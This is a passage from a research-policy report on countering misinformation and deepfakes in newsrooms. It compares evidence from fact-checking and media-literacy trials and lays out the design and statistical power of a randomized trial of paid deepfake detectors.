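**Core funding** pays for the people who do all of this. Surveys record which fact-checkers have money, but comparing rich and poor organisations can't show what a grant does, because funders choose the stronger applicants. A funder with more qualified applicants than grants could choose among them by lottery, as Internews did in Bolivia, and a year later compare the organisations that got grants with those that didn't.

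A little evidence suggests that newsrooms can earn money from being trustworthy. When the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung showed some readers how hard it is to tell AI-made pictures from real ones, their trust in news fell slightly but their visits to its website rose by 2.5%. Five months later, they were a little more likely to have kept their subscriptions. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* registers a trial of this kind with about 150,000 subscribers of a German news outlet. Community radio stations without subscribers can't use this business model.

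In workshops that Gamage and colleagues ran, South Asian journalists and activists preferred locally governed solutions to technical fixes designed elsewhere. Their preference is a good reason to try local desks and shared data first, but it isn't evidence that these work.

### The evidence side by side

| Intervention | Tested on | What was measured | Result | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
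| Single fact-check | Online participants in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the UK | Belief in the checked claim | 0.59 points lower on a five-point scale, mostly lasting over two weeks | A published fact-check that people read |
| Fact-checks by WhatsApp for six months | 4,543 English-speaking South Africans | Judging new stories | +0.06 SD with paid quizzes, little without | One text every two weeks, plus payments |
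| Following a WhatsApp channel | 601 Brazilians | Belief in misinformation | No change | A regular channel |
| Six written tips | Urban and rural Indians | Judging stories | +0.11 SD in the urban sample, none in the rural one | A few minutes per person |
| One-hour lesson | 1,224 people in Bihar | Identifying false stories | No average effect | A home visit |
| Four classes | 13,592 students in Bihar | Judging stories | +0.32 SD, and +0.26 SD after four months | Six hours per student, 50 teachers |
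| Lessons on deepfake pictures | 1,200 Americans | Telling real from AI-made | Up to +13 points | A short online lesson |
| Talk on AI-made pictures | 32 US analysts | Telling real from AI-made | +9 points straight afterwards | 30 minutes with an expert |
| Verification workshops | 145 Bolivian journalists | Knowledge and published work | No published results | Six hours, and about $200 per story |
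| Tiplines, volunteers' notes, expert desks | Users of each service | Mostly activity | Effect on verdicts or beliefs unknown | Staff or volunteers |
| Paid detectors, local data | Sample items | Accuracy of the software | Often large gains, effect on newsrooms unknown | Licences, or recordings and engineers |

The effects in different rows are not directly comparable because the trials used different stories and scales, and belief in one corrected claim is much easier to change than judgement of unfamiliar stories. Researchers have chosen to run far more trials of interventions for the public than of interventions for newsrooms, but this doesn't show that money spent on the public achieves more.

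### A trial of newsroom tools

To test whether newsrooms reach better verdicts with a paid detector whose threshold they have set on local clips, a funder should randomly assign whole newsrooms rather than individual journalists, because colleagues share logins and advice. The Bolivian researchers assigned whole outlets wherever several applicants worked together. Newsrooms that don't get the tool at first could receive it six months later, which makes it easier to persuade them to take part.

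The researchers would then send all the newsrooms the same kinds of test items, mixed in with their ordinary work and with their agreement. These would be voice notes, pictures and texts in the newsroom's own languages, forwarded through the apps people use there, and the researchers would know the origin of each. Most should be genuine, as in a real inbox. For each item, somebody who doesn't know which group the newsroom is in would record:

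- whether the verdict was right, wrong or left open, separately for genuine and synthetic items
- the hours from the item's arrival to a first finding the newsroom could publish
- the staff time and money it took

Evaluations need to report results for genuine items separately, because a newsroom could catch more fakes by calling more things fake. They also need to measure speed, since a tool that adds a day to every check may do harm even if it is accurate.

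The number of newsrooms limits such a trial much more than the number of items. Verdicts from one newsroom tend to be alike, because the same few people make them, so each extra item adds less information than the one before:

effective number of verdicts = all verdicts / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of items per newsroom and ρ (rho) measures how alike one newsroom's verdicts are, from 0 for no more alike than chance to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.1, 40 newsrooms that judge 30 items each produce 1,200 verdicts, but these are worth only about 308 independent ones. The table shows the smallest improvement that a trial would detect four times out of five, if newsrooms without the tool get 70% of verdicts right:

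| Newsrooms | Items each | Smallest detectable improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 15 points |
| 40 | 100 | 13 points |
| 100 | 30 | 9 points |

More than tripling the number of items gains two points, while increasing the number of newsrooms two and a half times gains six. Africa has only about 66 fact-checking projects, so a trial of 100 newsrooms there would have to include ordinary newsrooms as well. This would be useful because it would bring in local radio stations, about which the least is known.

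A smaller trial could instead randomize, for each test item, whether a newsroom sees the detector's score, so that each newsroom serves as its own comparison. With 40 newsrooms and 30 items each, this could detect an improvement of about 7 points. The same approach would suit an expert desk that can't take every case, as long as urgent items always go to the experts. It can't test training or wages, because their effects carry over from one item to the next. To test training, researchers could swap two sets of items, as Kamali and colleagues did, and add a group that judges both sets without training.

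Whatever the design, the researchers should register it before they collect data and test the newsrooms again after six months or a year. The second test should include fakes from generators released since the first, because a newsroom that has learned the flaws of last year's synthetic voices may be no better than an untrained one at recognising this year's.
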